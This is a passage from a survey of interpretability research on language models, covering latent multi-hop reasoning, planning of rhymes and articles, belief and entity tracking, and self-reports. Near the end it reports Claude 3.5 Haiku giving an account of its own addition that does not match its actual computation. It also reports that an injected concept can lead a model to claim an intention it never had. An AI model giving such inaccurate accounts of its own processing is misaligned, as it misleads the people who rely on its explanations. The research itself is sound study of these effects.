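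In another attempt, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge in a middle layer. It learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. They suggest that the bridge may also have the wrong form. A network learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The vector that produces "Hay" may not work as an input for recalling Hay's birthplace.

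### Learning to combine facts

Small networks can learn to combine facts with enough training. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,000 entities, with 20 facts about each. The training data included all 40,000 facts and many two-hop combinations of them. The researchers held back other combinations for testing and kept 5% of the facts out of all the training combinations.

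After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right, but it had never got more than about 9% of the new combinations right. The researchers kept training it, and after roughly 50 times as many steps it got nearly all the new combinations right. Researchers call improvement that comes long after a network has fitted its training data "grokking".

The network seems to have memorised each combination separately at first. During grokking, it developed a two-step method in which the lower layers found the bridge and the upper layers used it to find the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the vector that held the bridge with one from a different question. This had little effect on the answer before grokking and a much larger effect afterwards.

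Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much the network has to store. In one version of the experiment, the training data had about 342,000 combinations of facts, nine times the number of facts used in them. Memorising these combinations along with the facts would mean storing about 380,000 items. The two-step method needs one copy of the facts in the lower layers and at most a second copy in the upper layers, so no more than 80,000 items. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours solutions that need less storage.

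The explanation predicts that networks will change methods sooner when there are more combinations per fact, and they did. With 18 combinations per fact, the network got 97% of new combinations right before it had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the number of entities without changing this ratio did not make the change happen sooner.

The network never learned to combine facts that had been absent from all training combinations, even after two million steps. Nothing in training pushed it to store a second copy of those facts in its upper layers. It did better on comparisons, such as which of two people is older, where a network can look up both facts in parallel. It could compare even facts that the training data had never used in a comparison.

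Ordinary text may not give models enough of this practice. Pan and colleagues report research finding that natural text often contains too few combinations to trigger grokking, though adding artificial ones can help. They also describe evidence that large models grok different kinds of material at different times. This could help explain why a model can combine facts about countries but not years.

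Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit with facts in ordinary sentences. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2 models on their biographies. The models could recall about 97% of individual facts, but almost never correctly answered two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding combined facts about some of the people to pretraining raised two-hop accuracy to as much as 76% for those people, but it stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone else.

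On its own, the extra text helped only when its sentences left the friend unnamed. Scores on three-hop questions stayed at 1% or 2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues think the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts. If so, even the 76% score may come more from memory than from reasoning.

### Why the second fact matters more

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment and added questions in which only one of the two facts was absent from the training combinations. The network eventually learned to answer many of these questions when the first fact was the one left out, but never did when it was the second.

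This asymmetry may also explain the results with invented facts. Llama could use the new fact that Nadia likes Scala because the second fact, about Scala's creator, had probably appeared in many contexts during training. With Russ and Hay, the second fact was also new.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to what the upper layers learn from individual facts. Given "Hay was born in", the network's lower layers can already find "Showing". The upper layers only need to turn this result into an output, which the researchers found they do with an almost linear transformation. For a two-hop question about where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers find Hay, and the upper layers must then look up Hay's birthplace, which they haven't been trained to do.

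The lower layers seem to produce a proper intermediate conclusion. In one test, the researchers replaced the vector for the bridge with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. As the network learned to generalise, it increasingly gave the right answer despite the replacement. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy. The network had therefore learned to represent an entity in much the same way regardless of which fact led to it, and later layers used that representation.

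The researchers fixed the failures in two ways. One was to train the upper layers separately on facts in the form of internal vectors, without any two-hop answers. The other was to run the network through the same layers twice. This looped design makes each stored fact available for both steps, and the second pass must use the first pass's output as its input. With this design, the network learned to answer every type of question in the test, including those where neither fact had appeared in a training combination.

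### More hops in newer models

The strongest models have become much better at latent reasoning since GPT-4o. In a new test in January 2026, models had to answer questions without written steps. One two-hop question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 about 10% and 4%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

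Questions like this join largely unrelated facts, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the combinations. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. But Gemini's scores were achieved with filler tokens, which are meaningless extra text after the question. Without them, it got 46% and 18%. Gemini 3 Pro also had no setting to turn off its written reasoning, so the test counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text that the test couldn't detect.

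OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can apparently handle longer chains. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 questions and asked each at least 20 times. One group of questions starts with a city and asks for the inventor its airport is named after. The model then has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the question longer by describing the city, Belgrade, less and less directly:

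| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

All four versions have the same answer, so a general preference for that element can't explain why Astra's accuracy falls. This is what we would expect if the model had to complete each step and sometimes failed. Subramani's rough estimate, based on a small set of handwritten questions, is that Astra's limit is about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. A larger benchmark in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tests lookups of up to ten hops. Astra got all 1,000 questions right, while GPT-5.5 got 63%.

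Astra's design may be part of the reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a looped design like the one that solved the problem in Zhang and colleagues' small networks. OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the amount of looping. Subramani suspects that even limited looping helps a lot, because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, but says OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater intelligence. Comparing otherwise similar models with and without looping would test these explanations better than accuracy scores, which can't settle the question.

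### Which cases count as reasoning-like

A reasoning-like process needs an intermediate conclusion that affects the answer, and it should work for combinations that the model hasn't seen. Few experiments have tested both in the same model:

| Case | Does the answer depend on the bridge? | Does it work for new combinations? |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, alongside a shortcut | Not tested |
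| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a country as the bridge | Not tested | Usually |
| The same models, with a year as the bridge | Not tested | Rarely |
| Llama 3 8B, with one invented fact | Not tested directly | Sometimes |
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, with two separately learned invented facts | No sign of it | No |
| Small grokked transformers, if training combinations used the second fact | Yes | Yes |
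| The same transformers, if they didn't | The bridge forms, but later layers can't use it | No |
| GPT-6 Astra on Subramani's questions | Not tested | Probably |

Only the small grokked transformers clearly meet both criteria. It is reasonable to call the process behind Haiku's answer about Dallas reasoning-like because it passes the tests of its mechanism, though a shortcut also contributed. Llama's success with one invented fact also counts as reasoning-like. Nobody replaced Llama's representation of Scala, but it is hard to see how the model could have got from Nadia to Scala's creator without representing Scala.

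The high scores with countries probably reflect the same kind of process, since Yang and colleagues removed the most obvious shortcuts. Astra's results also suggest this, but they are based only on answers. The failures with two invented facts show that the models in that experiment had not learned a general rule for combining any two facts they know. They seem to need practice with the particular second fact, or at least with facts like it.

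## Planning words ahead of time

When Haiku works out that Dallas is in Texas, it uses the result immediately to predict the next word. A poet may need to choose a rhyming word well before using it, because the rest of the line has to lead there. A model writing verse could leave the rhyme until it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the word early and write towards it.

### Three meanings of planning

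Researchers use the word "planning" for three different findings. Suppose a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant":

- **The later word is readable.** A probe can recover "accountant" from the model's activity before the model writes "an".
- **The later word is chosen early.** Changing that early activity changes which profession the model eventually names.
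- **The later word shapes the words before it.** The representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a".

A model plans in a strong sense only if its representation of a later word affects the words that come before it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why weaker evidence isn't enough. If a model only counted 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its later tokens, but the model wouldn't need to plan. A model may also represent "Austin" early in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" either way, so the early representation doesn't affect the words leading up to "Austin".

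### The couplet ending in "rabbit"

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important parts of the attribution graph were at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later promoted that word at the end of the line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, with cues for sound and meaning combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

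The researchers tested this by changing the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku tended to end the line with "habit". When they also suppressed "habit" and injected features for "green", taken from another poem, it could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. They tried this last intervention at each position in turn, and it affected the final word only when applied at the line break. The features for the planned words were active only there, so the model apparently used attention to carry the information to later positions.

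The planned word also affected the middle of the line. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" produced "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison. This is planning in the strong sense, though these results don't show whether training built the features through pre-caching.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" or "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Some lines were more awkward, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

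Without such injections, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They suggest that their set of features may have missed some planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan. The 70% success rate measures how often Haiku follows an inserted plan, not how often it forms its own, so it can't be used to choose between these explanations.

### Reading later tokens from earlier activity

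Other researchers have looked for information about later tokens without first testing whether the model uses it. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied the base model GPT-J-6B. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next token is "New", and they tested whether the vector at "in" also contains information about "York". They copied the vector into an unrelated prompt, optimised to bring out this kind of information, and checked whether the model continued as it had originally. With vectors from the middle layers, this recovered the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing from the preceding token alone.

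The 48% figure is partly due to the new prompt, which also included the token in between, such as "New". A linear reading of the vector, without that token, was right only about a quarter of the time. Pal and colleagues also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Their results show that information about later tokens is often present, but "York" is probably a breadcrumb. The model needs information about the city to predict "New", and the same information then helps it predict "York".

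In ordinary text, information about upcoming tokens fades quickly with distance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three open models to predict tokens at various distances ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on how common each token is.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes to predict more general properties of a whole response from the model's activity on the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted, better than chance, how long the response would be, how many steps a mathematical solution would take, which animal would appear in a story and which answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. The probes also worked on prompts from datasets they were not trained on. Predictions were better for larger models within each model family, but not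 consistently across families.

But the prompt already contains much of this information. A difficult problem usually needs more steps than an easy one, so a probe could succeed by detecting the problem's difficulty, even if the model hasn't decided anything about its solution.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the result about animals by taking two prompts that led to different animals and replacing all the activity at the last token of one with activity from the other. If the probe had found the model's choice, the animal should have switched. It switched less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, including one of Dong and colleagues' models. The choice could still have been stored at an earlier position, which they did not change. But even an early choice of animal might not count as a plan in the strong sense, because the stories introduced the animals with phrases like "a small, curious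 fox", which would suit many other animals.

### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Attribution graphs are expensive to make, so Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, developed a cheaper test. They applied it to 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhymes, they averaged a model's activity at the end of 85 first lines. To change the rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", for instance, they would add this vector at a single token:

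steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme under steering about as often as they produced the correct one without it.

This is weaker evidence of an early choice than it seems. The steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers, where the vector still largely represents the word itself. Steering there is much like changing the word in the prompt. It would have the same effect on a model that selected a rhyme only just before producing it, by attending to that earlier word.

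Maar and colleagues' second test gives better evidence, because it examines the words before the rhyme. They took the second line by itself, removed its last word and had the same model fill the gap. For example, one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the model had been writing towards the rhyme, the rest of the line should make a word like "trick" more likely even when "brick" is no longer in the prompt. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, they produced the new rhyme about as reliably as they restored the original rhyme in ordinary lines.

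The researchers also asked questions that the models could answer with nouns such as "elephant" or "whale". Steering towards "whale" made the models choose "a" more often and "an" less often, before they named the animal. The researchers found this kind of effect in all 23 models. In both tasks, planning was generally stronger in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones, but even the smallest models showed some.

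### Knowing the word without preparing for it

Hanna and Ameisen applied a stricter standard to five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In sentences like the one about the accountant, every model usually wrote "a" when "a" was correct. When "an" was correct, only the largest model wrote it more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

A small model may be able to compute a later word but fail to choose earlier words that fit it. When four of five dogs went away, the smaller models could compute that one remained, yet wrote "there are 1 dog". Larger models were better at making the verb agree with a number they had not yet written.

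In the sentence about the accountant, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had made a mistake, making these features five times as strong greatly improved its choice of "an". Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the models' default.

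The same models planned much less in couplets. They wrote most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end of that line, attention brought in information about the required sound from the end of the first line. In the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme about 40% of the time by suppressing its features at the end of the first line and strengthening those of another rhyme. However, the words before the new rhyme led to it no better than the original words did.

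This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' conclusion that planning is universal, especially since both groups tested Qwen-3 models, but the groups used different standards. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test even if only its last few words lead to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen also found some planning over short phrases, such as a feature for "night" that was active before "in the night". Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry information about the rhyme and mainly affect the words near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's method also missed many rhyme features, which could have weakened their interventions. Most of the smaller models probably plan a few words ahead, but seldom a whole line.

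Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model must learn one mechanism to choose "an" and another to prepare for a rhyme. Teacher forcing may also reduce the pressure to plan, since the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a".

### Planning and improvising in the same model

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the line about the carrot, and it replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it promoted a later token and suppressing it removed that token, changed the next token, and changed at least one token in between. No feature met these conditions. Cues for the rhyming sound and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", seemed to combine to favour "habit" only at the end. Lindsey and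 colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku.

Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the same model had solved, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second item, which Python labels "1". Features for this "1" were already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

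This method can find plans at any distance, but strong suppression may disrupt a program for reasons unrelated to planning. The researchers excluded cases where the result was nonsense or the later token already appeared in the prompt, so the 13 tasks are useful as examples but not as an estimate of how often models plan when writing code. The base model solved seven of these tasks and also showed signs of planning, so instruction tuning probably improved an existing ability.

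### Where models keep the rhyme

Haiku's plan was at the line break, but most open models seem to work differently. Ma and Rui tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break could predict the rhyming word well. The researchers then took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activity from one to the other at a single position. This is how often the second line took on the new rhyme:

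| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

The Qwen and Llama models apparently did not use the rhyme at the line break, although it was readable there. But in Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads carried most of the relevant information from the rhyme word to the line break, where the model used it. The percentages are rough because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines.

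Size alone can't explain this, since Llama 70B is larger than Gemma 27B. Maar and colleagues also found that they could steer the much smaller Gemma 2 9B at the line break. The models' design or training must matter too.

A model may still plan without storing anything at the line break. It can look back at the rhyme word each time it writes a token, and choose words that will lead to a rhyme. The evidence from Haiku is more striking because the features at the line break represented a specific word, "rabbit", that was not in the prompt.

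### Whether the plan is just an association

A sceptic could say that Haiku simply associates "grab it" with "rabbit", much as people associate "salt" with "pepper". Haiku may well find its candidates this way, and that part of the process looks intuition-like. The sound of "grab it" suggests "rabbit" and "habit", and the carrot may give "rabbit" an advantage.

But a link between "grab it" and "rabbit" doesn't explain why suppressing "rabbit" also removes the comparison from the middle of the line, or why the position of the intervention matters. Lindsey and colleagues found that injecting the "green" features just before the last word had no effect. If those features simply made the word "green" more likely, injecting them there should work at least as well as injecting them at the line break.

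The injected features might instead work by changing the topic. "Green" could suggest a meadow, and a line about a meadow could easily end in "green". Some examples from Haiku fit this explanation. When the researchers steered one line towards "rabbit", for instance, it ended in "a timid hare".

The choice between "a" and "an" is harder to explain by topic, because "an" has nothing to do with accountancy. The features for "accountant" could still make "an" more likely directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the features for the planned word while holding all the model's other features fixed, so that only a direct effect on the output was possible. Strengthening them in this way harmed the choice of article as often as it helped. The earlier improvement must therefore have depended on intermediate features, such as those that promote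 "an".

A model might also store "an accountant" as a single unit, so it wouldn't need to plan "accountant" before choosing "an". Hanna and Ameisen found similar results for "is 1 dog left", which a model is less likely to store as a unit.

An association can therefore supply a word that later becomes part of a plan. In its couplet, Haiku formed an intermediate result, "rabbit", and used it to choose earlier words as well as the last one, which makes the process reasoning-like. It is less clear that Haiku deliberated, because two candidate words were active at the line break but the experiments don't show Haiku comparing the lines that each would produce.

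## Stories a model follows and stories it tells about itself

A model writing a couplet can prepare for the rhyme because it will certainly need one. In a story, it is harder to predict which details will matter. If Bob fills a bottle with beer, the bottle may never come up again, or someone may ask much later what another character thinks is in it. A network could continually update a full picture of the scene, or it could label details as they appear and look for the relevant ones later.

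### Who believes what

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied three post-trained models with stories like this one. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The right answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if the question is what Bob believes it contains.

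In Llama 3 70B, the route to "coffee" seems to have four steps:

1. The network labels everything by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the containers and drinks get similar labels.
2. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the position of the word "coffee", where they serve as an address. This binds the character, the container and the drink together.
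3. The question brings the same two labels to the last position of the prompt, where they serve as a pointer. Attention finds the matching address and brings back the label "second drink", but not yet the word.
4. That label becomes a new pointer. Attention follows it to "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. To test it, they used a second story in which Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were new, so the right answer was "tea". They copied the vector at the last position from this story into the original one. Copying it from a layer after 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 test cases, because the vector already contained the word. Copying it from layers 34 to 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At that stage the vector contained only the label "first drink", and the first drink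 in the original story was beer. A simple association between Carla and a drink would not produce this answer.

If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, he should also believe that the cup contains coffee. The model apparently handles this with another lookback, from the question to the sentence about who can see whom. When the researchers replaced activity at that sentence with activity from a story in which the character could see the other, the answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink. This worked only up to layer 23, while replacing activity at the question worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, they had to replace both, presumably because the pointer and the address would otherwise not match.

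The process is reasoning-like because a later step uses the label "second drink" as an intermediate result, though it is closer to looking something up than to working something out. The stories also followed a fixed template, and the prompt included an instruction to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes two kinds of label besides order of appearance, one that finds an item through the name it appeared with and one that points directly to the item.

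### Beliefs, photographs and Python

The earlier story about Anna, whose keys Ben moved while she was away, follows a test of whether children understand false beliefs. Language models can pass such tests, but they may not do it by representing minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares stories about beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. It also uses short Python programs in which a copy of a list keeps its old values after the original changes.

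In Qwen2.5 14B, one group of attention heads encoded whether the belief, photograph or copy still matched the current facts. A mostly separate group in later layers then retrieved the old or the new answer. The first group was very similar across all three tasks. The researchers measured the average difference in these heads' activity between outdated and accurate photographs, then added it to their activity on stories about beliefs. This shifted the answers by 23 logits, compared with 21 for the equivalent difference from beliefs. Transfer was weaker in other directions, and the difference from beliefs had only 36% of the full effect on Python programs.

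The model therefore seems to answer questions about false beliefs partly by using a general check for outdated records. In people, one brain region responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, and Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also have a mechanism just for beliefs. But a mechanism that works for photographs and code is better evidence of a general method than one that works only for stories resembling the famous test.

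The method can still fail on complicated plots. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Melanie Sclar and others, who searched for difficult stories about people entering, leaving, talking and moving objects. GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 70B answered none correctly. Both models are now old, and adults also make mistakes on altered versions of these tests.

### Updated step by step or reconstructed when asked

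In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined whether models update something like a mental picture with every sentence, as people often imagine readers do. The models read a text that lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being put in, removed or moved, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

The researchers trained probes on the vector at the final "the" in CodeLlama 13B. Probes for whether an object was in Box 1 were right nearly 90% of the time for objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. The vector therefore described the box in question but not the whole scene. The researchers also did not find updated contents at the sentences that described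 the changes. Nor did they find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers than its final contents. The model seems to gather all the relevant changes at once, when the text finally names a box.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion by studying swaps. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and someone swaps their contents. When asked what was in Box R, the models they tested matched it to the second place in the original list and retrieved "sock" from there. They did not seem to have updated the record for Box R after the swap. The researchers then used a prompt whose answer was in the first place to change where certain attention heads attended. This made the model favour "rabbit", the first object in the original list.

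Reconstruction leads to some odd mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that "Remove the hat from Box 0" attaches a "removed" tag to the hat itself, not to the hat in that particular box. This causes no trouble if each object appears in only one box and never returns. They therefore wrote stories in which it should cause trouble, and measured how often each model wrongly left out the object:

| What happens in the story | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
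|---|---|---|
| Someone is told to remove a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best layer brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two kinds of story. This is unusually good evidence for a mechanism, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict mistakes the standard test had not revealed.

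Models can learn a more systematic method if they need one. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 shuffles. Even these models did not apply the shuffles one at a time. They combined neighbouring shuffles into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on:

shuffles 1 to 4 = (1 then 2) then (3 then 4)

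Each round doubles the number of shuffles the network has combined, so seven rounds are enough for 100. Some models also tracked whether the shuffles amounted to an odd or even number of swaps between two objects, which rules out half of the possible final orders. Models that relied on this shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences. All the models were almost perfect up to about the length they had trained on, after which their accuracy fell sharply.

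What a model tracks probably depends on what it has to predict along the way. Othello-GPT represents the board throughout the game because the board determines which moves are legal next. Li and colleagues' models had to give the order after every shuffle. In the box stories, most of the contents don't affect any prediction until the final sentence, so training does little to make a model keep them all up to date. Such a model has only part of a narrative-like process. It can recover who has what, but it seems to assemble the answer from labelled pieces of text, without maintaining a complete picture of the scene.

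### Two characters at one position

Models can also lose track of a story because of how they store information about neighbouring characters. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3 32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience. At the end of each sentence, probes could recover the trait of the character just described and usually that of the character before. The model stored the two traits in different directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

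Suppose a list reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." A probe could read Alice's height from the words about Alice and from the previous-character slot in the words about Bob, but the model used the two slots for different questions. Changing the height stored in the previous-character slot affected whether the model reported a conflict between neighbouring characters, and changing the name stored there affected its answer to "Who came after Alice?". Changing that slot had almost no effect when the model was asked whether anyone was tall or what the tall character was called. For those questions, it relied on the words about Alice.

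This suggested that models would have difficulty with sentences requiring two full descriptions at the same word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Most people can easily tell that Bob prepares drinks. Qwen3 32B did barely better than chance on such sentences, and several much larger models often failed too, though most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, usually handled the difficult version correctly, but nobody knows whether they store both facts at one word or spread them over several.

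### The author behind the text

A model may also need to track the author of a text, even when the text never mentions them. The writer known as janus developed this idea in a 2022 LessWrong post, "Simulators". On this view, a base model is like a set of physical laws for text, and the characters it produces are like things that exist under those laws. The model continues a lecture as a knowledgeable lecturer would and a confused forum post as a confused person would, without being either of them. Post-training then makes the helpful assistant the character it usually produces.

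The theory of prediction gives this view some support. Estimating a writer's mood helps to predict punctuation, and estimating the writer's knowledge, opinions and purpose should likewise help to predict words. Small transformers do form similar estimates of simple hidden states.

Less internal evidence comes from full-sized base models. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying other models, reports that Pythia models have separate attention heads for personal beliefs and for beliefs attributed to someone else. These heads formed while the models were learning to predict text, and disabling them damaged the corresponding abilities. This shows that learning to predict text can produce components that keep different people's beliefs separate, but not that a base model infers who wrote each text.

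Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to guess when a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, but it completed a sentence about his sport with "Pickleball" when given the sentence without the usual conversation format. Lindsey and colleagues found that this format activates the "can't answer" features. Whether the model guesses therefore depends on whether it is continuing ordinary text or writing as the assistant character. Runjin Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025) identifies directions for traits such as flattery in two post-trained models. Adding one of these directions to the residual stream made the model show more of the trait.

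Bogdan and Lindsey also compared conversations in which the user and the assistant described themselves with conversations in which they described other people. The network stored the traits in much the same way in both. This fits the idea that the assistant is one character among others, at least for the 15 traits they tested.

These results support the claim that models represent characters and use those representations to choose words. They do not show that a base model continues all text by modelling an author. Much of the text it predicts, such as tables and computer logs, has no obvious character behind it, and a model could learn different habits for different formats without representing a person. Still, the character view raises the question of whether an assistant's account of how it reached an answer describes the computation that produced the answer or only what such a character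 would plausibly say.

### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. An attribution graph for the answer showed the same two parallel paths as before, one for the sum's size and one for its last digit. Haiku's explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but not the way the network added them.

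Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different ways the network learns to add and to explain addition. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives right answers, which can produce a method that nobody has written down. The network learns to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text, most of which describe carrying. Unless training rewards explanations that match the computation, there is little reason to expect them to match.

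People make similar mistakes. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair but said they chose it for its quality. When asked whether position had affected their choice, almost all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their behaviour using shared ideas about what usually causes it, not by observing their own thinking.

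Haiku's explanation looks much like confabulation, a false account given without meaning to deceive. But carrying the 1 does justify the answer 95, while the shoppers' reasons could not have justified their choice, because the stockings were the same. "How did you get that?" can also be a request to show why an answer is right, and Haiku's explanation would be a good reply to that.

### Detecting an injected concept

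One false explanation doesn't show that models can never report anything about their internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report.
- This influence must be internal, so the model cannot simply read its earlier output and draw a conclusion.
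- The network must represent something about its own state before it puts the report into words.

Haiku's account of carrying does not meet the first condition. A model's learned description of itself as a transformer would meet the first but not the second.

To test the second and third, Lindsey took a direction for a concept, such as "dust", and added it to the model's residual stream. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so the detections weren't just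 a result of the injection making it more agreeable.

Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied that it noticed nothing and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". In successful trials, the model often also described how the thought felt, but Lindsey warns that these details may be made up. The fourth condition has only indirect support, because the experiments did not identify the network's representation of its own state.

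Another of Lindsey's experiments connects more directly with human confabulation. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, and changing that activity could make it claim an intention it never had.

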